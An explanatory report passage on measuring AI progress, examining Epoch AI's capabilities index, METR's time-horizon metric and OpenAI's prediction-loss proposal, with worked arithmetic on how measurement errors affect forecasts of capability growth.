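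Burnham then compared the components with those from random data of the same shape. The first was far larger than chance would produce, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise. Models scored high on the second component if they were good at operating computers and doing office tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague who saw this pattern recognised it as Claude's. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Burnham named the component "Claudiness".

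The evidence for this component is weaker than its memorable name suggests. Many scores were missing, and Burnham filled each gap with an estimate from the five most similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than they are. But later results are consistent with it. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) calculated a separate index for each subject and found that most generations of Claude did better at software engineering, and worse at mathematics, than expected from their general scores. The mathematics gap may be closing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general scores.

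Burnham offers two explanations for the large first component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability drives results on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving that ability improves results on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on each of them because customers want them all. Both worlds would produce similar benchmark scores. Thomson's imaginary mind likewise produced a general factor without a general ability. Burnham considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

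A model that leads the index should also do well at a job that no benchmark covers, but only in the deep world. Burnham suggests testing this by checking whether scores on an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual follow the general component. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't tell what is unusual for it.

Practitioners can avoid part of the problem by using the separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For example, a model with a general score of 155 may have a mathematics score of 160. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general score despite being very capable in its own field.

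### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI's researchers have used the scale several times to test whether progress has accelerated. Each time, they found that the pace had roughly doubled.

| Analysis | Slower pace per year | Faster pace per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, before and after April 2024 | 0.35 units | 0.69 units | 1.95 |
| Epoch AI, before and after April 2024 | 8.3 points | 15.5 points | 1.85 |
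| Epoch AI, non-reasoning and reasoning models | 6 points | 14 points | 2.3 |

In the second analysis, Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to the 17 models that had set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025, joined at the date that best fit the data. That date was 8 April 2024, but the 90% interval ran from March 2023 to August 2024. The interval for the speed-up was also wide, from 1.3 to 3.1 times. Two lines fitted better than one, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. But Epoch AI did not compare them with a smooth curve, so the data could also fit a gradual acceleration with no particular starting date.

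In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* fitted eight kinds of trend, including smooth curves, to four measures of capability: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, a new index of mathematics benchmarks, and another based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It then checked how well each trend predicted the performance of later models. The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best description used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast.

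WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML's conditions are unlike those developers train for, since a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect an acceleration reliably. The three measures that did show acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically, so developers can train models by trial and error. Epoch AI accepts that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

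### Where the units come from

In August 2026, Gregory Lewis, then a contractor for the research group Forethought, argued that the index cannot support such findings. Epoch AI says that the scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis's first objection is that this equal spacing comes from the assumed logistic curve, much as the spacing of IQ points comes from the decision to fit ranks to a bell curve.

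A change of labels shows how much depends on the curve. Suppose that someone replaces every capability C with C′ = e^C. The formula becomes

expected score = σ(α(ln C′ − D))

The second version predicts exactly the same scores as the first, so no benchmark result could favour one over the other. But a series of models that improves in a straight line on the first scale improves exponentially on the second. The first version is simpler, which is a reason to use it for calculation, but that does not show that its units are equal amounts of capability.

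Ho and colleagues' own robustness check supports Lewis on this point. They replaced the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted about equally well. The line explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, and the logistic curve explained 86.4%. But the two versions space models quite differently. A rise from 50% to 60% and a rise from 89% to 99% are equal on the straight line, while on a logistic curve with a steepness of 1 they are 0.4 and 2.5 units.

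Lewis does not think this alone overturns the broad picture. He found that scores on the index correlate at about 0.97 with models' rank order, so a graph of ranks looks much like a graph of scores. Ho and colleagues also found that their estimates changed little when they used different benchmarks to set the scale's zero and unit.

A defender could answer that the index shows some of the regularity that justified trust in thermometers. Capability on Ho and colleagues' scale rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, even though the scale was fitted without any data on compute. This supports the scale, but the relation is far from a law. When training compute rose by a factor of about 2.7, capability rose by 0.20 units in Meta's Llama 2 family but only 0.12 in Llama 3.1.

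This uncertainty also affects estimates made from the index. Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability about sixfold each year. But their estimates ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold one, depending on which Llama family they used to relate computing power to capability.

Lewis also argues that even equal units would measure the wrong thing, namely success at benchmark questions. Nobody knows how that success converts into ability at mathematics or programming in general. One extra unit might add little to a model's usefulness at one point on the scale and a great deal at another. Epoch AI partly agrees, since it warns that other things people care about may not scale linearly with the index.

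### Newer benchmarks and reasoning models

Lewis's second objection could also explain the 2024 acceleration. Reasoning models appeared at about the same time as many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, which are the tasks these models do best. The index may have started to rise faster partly because it began to measure different skills.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose models have two skills, knowledge and reasoning, and until 2024 each improves by 1 unit a year. After 2024, reasoning improves by 1.5 units a year and knowledge by 0.5, so their average still improves by 1. If the old benchmarks depend equally on both skills but the new ones give reasoning 80% of the weight, measured progress rises to

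(0.8 × 1.5) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 1.3 units a year

Reasoning really did speed up in this example. The mistake would be to call it an acceleration in general capability.

Lewis found some support for this account in the fitted curves. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards are about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones, and about twice as steep when he removed the penalty on extreme values. A steeper curve means that a benchmark separates models more sharply, which would happen if the newer benchmarks better matched the skills on which recent models differ. But the formula is designed to allow for differences in steepness, and newer benchmarks could be steeper for other reasons, such as a narrower range of difficulty. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive.

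Researchers can use the formula to distinguish faster progress from a change in the benchmarks only if they assume that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from its position and steepness. Lewis doubts this assumption because real benchmarks follow an S-shape only approximately. Without the assumption, researchers could still say which of two models is more capable, but not whether the gaps between successive models had grown.

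Epoch AI's other measures don't settle the dispute. Lewis points out that the mathematics index has only one benchmark from before 2024, MATH Level 5, and that it is 30% to 40% less steep than the later ones, so the same distortion could affect that index. He expects no such distortion in WeirdML because it is a single benchmark, and it showed no acceleration. Epoch AI's explanation, that developers have not trained models for WeirdML's unusual conditions, fits that result just as well. Lewis raises a similar objection to METR's time horizon, which also joins sets of easier and harder tasks.

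Ho and colleagues tested how much the choice of benchmarks matters by dropping some at random, 100 times. Across these trials, the average pace of progress had a median of 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set. This suggests that no small group of benchmarks determines the long-run trend. The test doesn't resolve Lewis's objection, because the newer benchmarks in the full set favour reasoning, and those in a random selection usually will too. When Epoch AI updated its estimate in September 2026, it repeated the finding of faster progress without addressing his objection.

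The evidence supports the claim that models have improved faster on mathematics and programming benchmarks since 2024, but it does not establish a general acceleration. A stronger test would compare old and new models on the same wide range of tasks, including some that developers have not trained for and that a computer cannot easily mark.

The dispute also affects the argument from rapid progress. If the index overstates every model by the same amount, a forecast of when models will reach a given score is off by a fixed number of months, but if the slope is wrong, the forecast error grows every year. Over three years, 8.3 points a year adds up to 25 points and 15.5 adds up to about 46, a difference larger than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

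### Anthropic's internal version

Anthropic has adapted Epoch AI's code to build an internal index. An online reference page titled *Epoch AI* says the index covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with public index scores. In its documents for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic compared the slope of its internal index over different periods.

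A ratio of slopes avoids some of the problems with the scale, because changing the size of the units or moving the zero doesn't change the ratio. But the ratio still depends on the assumed curve, and on whether newer benchmarks measure the same mix of skills as older ones. Outsiders can test Lewis's objection on the public index, because Epoch AI publishes its data and code, but not on the benchmarks that Anthropic keeps private. However, questions in private benchmarks are less likely to leak into training data.

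A company deciding whether to release a model also needs to detect a change in pace soon after it happens, when only a few models have appeared since. Ho and colleagues simulated this situation. With realistic noise, their method detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But in simulations with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the conditions. They recommend using such a signal to prompt further investigation and combining it with other evidence.

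Even a real change in slope would not show what caused it. Progress could speed up because a company bought more computing power, because its researchers had a good idea, or because its AI models had begun to do much of the research. The last possibility would matter most for safety, and checking it requires evidence about how the company did its research.

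## METR's time horizon and the claim that fast growth outweighs measurement error

METR's time horizon measures AI ability in a familiar unit, the time a person needs to do a piece of work, so it is easier to interpret than a point on Epoch AI's index. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They also argued that growth is so steep that even a tenfold measurement error would not change their forecast much, a version of the argument from rapid progress that readers can check with arithmetic.

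### How METR measures a time horizon

The original suite had 170 automatically scored tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and speeding up a tool that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

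METR timed skilled people on the tasks in more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes after one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 21 tasks, researchers estimated the length instead.

Leaving out failed attempts probably makes the long tasks look shorter than they are, since people often failed them more than half the time. When Kwa and colleagues calculated the human participants' horizon the same way as a model's, it came to only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid participants for up to eight hours per task. The team considers this figure artificially low, partly because the pay scheme rewarded people for giving up early and moving on.

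Each model attempts each task about eight times. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length t:

chance of success = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here σ is the same logistic function that Epoch AI uses, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The main difference from Epoch AI's formula is that METR bases a task's difficulty on how long humans take to complete it, instead of estimating it from the models' scores.

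Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and β is 0.6. It has a 35% chance of completing a four-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a 24-minute task, so its 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon. Real models show a similar gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

Because METR fits one curve to tasks of all lengths, a model's measured horizon can fall when it succeeds at more tasks. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) describes editing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds at all the short tasks it failed. This lowers its horizon by about 25%, because the curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

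### From two seconds to the end of the scale

The time horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues estimated that it doubled every 207 days over this period, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the doubling times from the two suites. The first row uses the old estimates for models from before 2023, which METR did not retest.

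| Period | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Within weeks, the new suite was nearly too easy to measure models' limits. Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February, has an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives its 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Of the suite's 19 software tasks that METR expected to take people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time. It always failed so few tasks that METR could not tell how much further its ability extended.

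In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its results, and warned there that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A month later, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. For Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, so the developer's own data had partly replaced outside measurement.

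In November, METR published new results under a title that says the abilities needed for AI research are "improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse when the work required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

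### Why a tenfold error costs a forecaster so little

The claim about measurement error comes from the caption to the main graph in Kwa and colleagues' paper. They forecast that, within ten years, AI agents will do much of the software work that now takes people days or weeks, without human help. They write that the trend supports this forecast "even if the absolute measurements are off by a factor of 10". When METR announced the results, it estimated that a tenfold error would change the date when agents can do this by only about two years.

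This claim is narrower than the general argument that measurement flaws matter little. It concerns software tasks and a future date, and it covers only errors that multiply every model's time horizon by the same factor.

For errors of that kind, the arithmetic is sound. If the horizon is h₀ today and doubles every d months, it reaches a target H after

t = d × log₂(H / h₀)

Now suppose that METR's figures are k times too high. The true horizon today is h₀/k, so the wait becomes

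d × log₂(kH / h₀) = t + d × log₂ k

The extra delay is the doubling time multiplied by log₂ k, whatever the target. A tenfold error takes about 3.3 doublings to make up.

| Horizon overstated by | Delay if it doubles every 7 months | Delay if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7 months | 4 months |
| 10 times | 23 months | 13 months |
| 100 times | 47 months | 27 months |

A constant error matters less when progress is faster. Kwa and colleagues also have a good reason to trust the slope more than any one model's horizon. If the suite contains unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon rises, so much of the error cancels when they compare models.

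But the derivation treats both k and d as constants, and in practice either can change.

### Errors that change the slope

Suppose the measured horizon overstates the true one by a factor that itself doubles every e months. Growth rates subtract, so

1 / true doubling time = 1 / measured doubling time − 1 / e

A measured doubling time of seven months means about 1.71 doublings a year. If the error doubles every year, one of those doublings is spurious and only 0.71 is real, so the true doubling time is about 17 months. Kwa and colleagues asked when models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. That is about 6.5 doublings from o3's 110 minutes. Models would get there in early 2029 if each doubling takes seven months, but in 2034 if each takes 17, even if the figure for o3 was exactly right.

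Faster growth also makes this kind of error matter less. If the measured doubling time is four months, the same growing error means the true doubling time is six months. But if the error grows as fast as the measured horizon, the true horizon isn't growing at all.

METR's own revision shows that changing the tasks can change models' estimates by different factors. Time Horizon 1.1 lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023. The correction made progress look faster, so a changing error can also lead forecasters to expect a capability too late. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

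The estimated lengths of the longest tasks are another possible source of changing error. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In METR's (2026) note on the method's limits, one of the original paper's main authors passes on a colleague's warning that if these estimates are systematically too long or too short, METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

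Recent trends are more vulnerable to measurement error than the long one, as an invented example shows. If METR's times are right for one-hour tasks but double the true length for eight-hour tasks, a measured rise from one hour to eight looks like three doublings but is only two. If that rise took a year, the measured doubling time is four months and the true one is six. The same error hardly affects the trend since GPT-2, because the rise from two seconds to eight hours takes almost 14 doublings and only one of them is false. The seven-month trend is therefore fairly safe from this error, but a forecast based on the faster growth since 2024, which is already in dispute, is much less safe.

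Kwa and colleagues also found that two measures of similar work gave different growth rates. For models released in 2024, the horizon doubled every 143 days on METR's tasks but about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified. At those rates, the ratio between the two horizons doubles about every four and a half months. The team suspects that annotators underestimated how long the easiest SWE-bench Verified tasks take, which would make weak models look weaker and progress look faster.

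The true doubling time may also change. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the central finding of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If so, a forecaster who kept the old doubling time would expect each milestone too late. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the estimate.

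Forecasters also have to choose a shape for the trend. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports that forecasts depend heavily on this choice and that the data do little to show which shape is right. METR's note on limitations gives an example from a forecasting model by AI Futures. Changing one parameter, which controls how far growth departs from a plain exponential, moves the predicted arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. A constant tenfold error would move it by only about two years. Kwa and colleagues attribute most of their uncertainty to future changes in the trend and to differences between their tasks and real work, but their calculated range of dates covers neither.

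### Tidy tasks and messier work

METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work. They come with full instructions and a clear criterion for success. They involve no colleagues or competitors, the situation rarely changes unless the model changes it, and the model can usually recover from a single mistake.

Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters by rating their longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. But they improved at a similar rate on both, and the team found no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

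This is the best evidence that messiness acts as a roughly constant factor, which would delay a forecast without changing its slope. The range of tasks limits this evidence, because a program had to be able to mark even the messier ones. METR later found that performance drops substantially when it judges the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring.

There is also reason to expect the gap to grow. METR points out in its note that developers train models extensively on tasks a computer can mark, so it is hard to build an automatically marked test that does not overestimate performance on real work. If developers put increasing effort into this training, scores on such tasks could rise faster than performance on other work. November's poor results on tasks that require judgement are consistent with this but do not show whether the gap is growing.

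The horizon also depends on whose time METR measures. The team took five real issues from one of its own repositories and gave them to the code's maintainers and to outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81, most likely because the maintainer already knew the code. The models' results fitted the contractors' times better. METR therefore advises reading a two-hour horizon as what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. If the ratio of 5 to 18 held generally and stayed constant, and the horizon doubled every seven months, models would reach a given horizon 16 to 29 months later when measured in maintainers' time. Five issues are too few to establish either assumption about the ratio.

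Differences between fields are larger still. According to METR's note, horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, which is again evidence for a constant factor, at least for the fields it tested.

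In some fields, however, no factor can convert one horizon into another, because task length does not reliably predict whether models succeed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) cites studies that found only a weak relation between how long tasks take humans and whether models succeed, both in understanding video and across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price, which ought to reflect the hours it takes, did not correlate with models' success. A lawyer or doctor therefore can't divide the software horizon by some number to get a horizon for legal or medical work.

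### How human time grows with difficulty

Lewis's main objection to the time horizon is that its exponential growth may say as much about people as about AI. Lewis suggests that the time a person needs grows exponentially with a task's difficulty:

time ≈ 10^(difficulty − ability), in suitable units

Suppose each step up in difficulty doubles the time people take, so that successive tasks take one, two, four and eight hours. A model that masters one more step each year improves by the same amount each year, but its time horizon doubles.

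Psychologists often model response times this way, with a difference in ability multiplying the time taken. METR's data also fit this kind of model, since different people's times on the same task vary roughly by multiples. Lewis also found that an AI model's horizon doubles with each gain of about six percentage points in its overall score on the suite. The graph of raw scores over time looks much like METR's graph, which uses a logarithmic scale.

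Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719, a gain of 426 minutes. Lewis argues that if capability were proportional to the time horizon, that one update would have added more capability than all AI research up to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds this implausible, as would most people who have used both models.

People who accept METR's caveats about measurement error often treat them as scaling factors, which matter little on an exponential curve. Lewis points out that multiplying every horizon by a constant leaves the gaps' relative sizes unchanged, so the gap between the two Opus models is still larger than everything before it. That conclusion can be avoided only if capability relates to time differently, for example logarithmically.

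This objection is decisive only against reading the graph as evidence that general capability is growing exponentially. METR's forecast can survive it, because an employer who wants to hand over month-long projects cares how long the projects are and need not care whether the models got there by equal steps of ability or by doublings. Lewis accepts that completing tasks twice as long could reasonably count as being twice as productive, because employers pay for labour by the hour. But the link between task length and productivity is loose. Lewis notes that coding agents have changed the way many programmers work, yet the horizon showed no unusual jump when this happened.

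Nguyen and Fithian used 228 tasks and 26 models to check how the time a task takes people relates to its difficulty for models. They let the data determine the curve between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, rather than assuming a straight line. The curve was close to straight over most of the range, as Lewis's account would predict if people and models find the same things hard. But it was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any more difficult. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their estimates also predicted success on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's method did.

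They don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially. They warn that the curve could flatten again or become unusually steep for tasks longer than those in the suite. Forecasts for month-long projects depend on neither happening, but METR has timed almost nobody on tasks in that range.

### What a horizon tells a prospective user

A constant error that has little effect on a forecast can be serious for someone who wants to use a model now. The model with a two-hour horizon in the earlier example had an 80% chance of completing a 24-minute task. If METR had overstated its horizon tenfold, the true horizon would be 12 minutes and the chance would be 35%, so the model would fail more often than not at tasks the user expected it to handle. With a doubling time of four months, the same error would move the forecaster's date by 13 months.

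Even an accurate time horizon doesn't show which tasks a model can do. GPT-5 had a 50% success rate at a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its success therefore depends mostly on the task, and running it again after a failure will often produce the same result. A firm would have to test the model on the firm's own tasks to learn which ones it can do.

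METR says in its note that a 50% horizon does not mean people can delegate all shorter tasks to the model. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially if its mistakes are costly and hard to spot. METR can't measure horizons at that level of reliability. According to the note, a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, more than the 228 in all of Time Horizon 1.1. Almost none could be faulty, because if 2% were broken, every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

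Doubling a model's time horizon does not double how much work people can hand over to it. A model that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take people longer to fix.

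## Prediction loss as a yardstick of intelligence

Benchmarks become less useful as models master their tasks, and METR has already struggled to find tasks long enough to test the best models. Prediction loss is a pretrained model's average error in predicting the next piece of unseen text. It can be measured on any text missing from the training data, so it doesn't require designing tasks. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies use prediction loss to help set shared limits on development. Twelve days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with cases in which models with almost the same loss differ greatly in capability.

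### How prediction becomes a score

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model repeatedly assigns probabilities to the tokens that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example "I really like chocolate". The higher the probability the model assigns to "chocolate" after "I really like", the better its prediction.

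If the model gives the correct tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

Researchers call the first quantity cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 0.5, "like" 0.8 and "chocolate" 0.25. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 0.22 and 1.39. The loss is their average, 0.77, and the perplexity is about 2.15. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between roughly two equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

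Prediction is equivalent to compression. An efficient code gives short labels to likely tokens and long ones to unlikely tokens. A token with probability one half takes one bit, and one with probability one quarter takes two. A model with a lower loss can therefore store the same text in fewer bits.

Prediction loss measures the base model, before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards the model for succeeding at practice tasks. Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants. Customers use only models that have been through both stages.

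### Pachocki's case for compression

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argues that most AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on very large amounts of data. Good prediction sometimes requires understanding. For example, a model can predict the last line of a calculation better if it can do the calculation.

Pachocki supported the argument by publishing the losses of OpenAI's base models, which companies rarely disclose. The test text is a fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase, held out from training. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), on the German site KIberblick, lists the main values. The third column below converts each loss to the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean, e^−loss), assuming OpenAI uses the formula above.

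| Model | Loss | Typical probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | below 0.8 | above 45% | large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 47% | groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |

According to KIberblick, Pachocki recalls that soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know which, and thinks that perhaps nobody is testing for them today. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a similar rapid series of advances in pretraining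 itself could come as soon as 2027.

Pachocki doubts that work on alignment and monitoring can keep up, so he proposes "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Companies would agree to stop at each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a named milestone, such as developing a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed the publication and called perplexity "a natural metric to track".

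KIberblick lists four weaknesses of prediction loss that Pachocki concedes. Each company measures loss on its own data, so losses cannot be compared between companies. A loss does not show which tasks a model can do. Reasoning at length before answering makes models far more capable without lowering their loss. Nobody knows how low the loss can go, because part of any text is unpredictable.

Only the part of the loss above the floor can shrink, so the size of an improvement is hard to judge when the floor is unknown. If the floor is 0.6, the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 removed about a fifth of that part (0.08 of 0.39), and a future step from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove almost half (0.07 of 0.16). If the floor is 0.3, the first step removed 12% and the second would remove 15%. Equal drops in loss on the same text mean equal savings in its compressed length, but nobody has shown that they mean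 equal gains in intelligence.

### What the historical record supports

Loss has better theoretical support as a measure of intelligence than a collection of exam questions. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) cites several studies in which models with lower loss on good-quality text also did better on later tasks. But it finds that models score higher on a benchmark when the word frequencies in their training text are closer to the benchmark's. Some of the link between loss and benchmark scores may therefore come from training on text similar to the benchmark's.

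Pachocki's record consists of a few loss values and the abilities that appeared around them. Many other quantities changed over the same years, which also weakens ARC Prize's claim that its puzzles tracked breakthroughs. The newer models were also trained with more reinforcement learning than GPT-3.5, so their mathematical results do not isolate the effect of lower loss.

A stronger test would be to name an ability in advance and predict the loss at which it will appear. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, commented that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 doesn't specify an ability either, so almost any impressive result in that range would seem to confirm it.

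Abilities are hard to infer from a loss because the formula averages over tokens. Suppose one token in a thousand requires difficult reasoning, and a new model raises the probability of the correct token from 1% to 90%. The loss falls by only 0.001 × ln 90, or about 0.0045, which is 2% of the improvement since GPT-3.5. Slightly better prediction of brackets and variable names could lower the loss by the same amount.

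A single average also hides differences between kinds of text. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) therefore measures how well models predict text from 546 separate domains. OpenAI's loss values were all measured on its own code, so they give little direct evidence about medicine or law.

### Did progress become seven times faster?

Two days after Pachocki's post, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of the 13 released models on OpenAI's chart. It fitted two straight lines and found a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast.

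The difference matters for a limit because a model starting from 0.76 would reach 0.70 in about five months at the new pace, but in almost three years at the old one.

The figure of seven depends heavily on the method and the baseline, however. The Swedish site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that METR's estimates range from four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend. The ratio is also large because the earlier pace was slow. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.06 a year on average between GPT-3.5 in late 2022 and 2026, when it reached 0.76, and the recent pace is less than three times that average.

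A change in OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could have flattened the earlier part of the curve. Zvi Mowshowitz discusses this concern in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the same tokenizer, and GPT-4o used another with a larger vocabulary. *Perplexity of a probability distribution* notes that such a change alone can alter perplexity, so scores from different vocabularies are not comparable.

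Suppose a model's total error on a piece of code is 1,000. If the old tokenizer divides the code into 1,100 tokens, the loss per token is 0.91. If the new one divides it into 1,000, the loss per token is 1.00, although the model predicts the code equally well. An uncorrected change like this could hide real progress after GPT-4 and make the later fall look more sudden. It would not explain the 2026 fall itself unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

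The choice of text could also distort the trend. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that developers now focus more on code in training, so a model may improve faster at predicting OpenAI's code than at predicting anything else. OpenAI also admits that its held-out set is small. Mowshowitz nevertheless doubts that measurement error produced the shape of the curve.

Even a real break may not start a lasting trend. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied the accumulated research and used computing power already available. The steep slope would then partly reflect a backlog, and a forecaster who extended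 it would overestimate future progress.

Anthropic's curve gives this explanation some support. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR says part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. A catch-up at OpenAI would produce this pattern, though Anthropic's apparent speed-up suggests that something else was happening too. Kaplan notes that only the shapes of the curves are comparable, because each company uses its own data and units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

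### Kaplan's counterexamples

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to basing a limit on it. If loss measured overall capability, models with equal loss should be about equally capable, and a model with lower loss should be more capable. Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Japanese site oaoage gives the figures in *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

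| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
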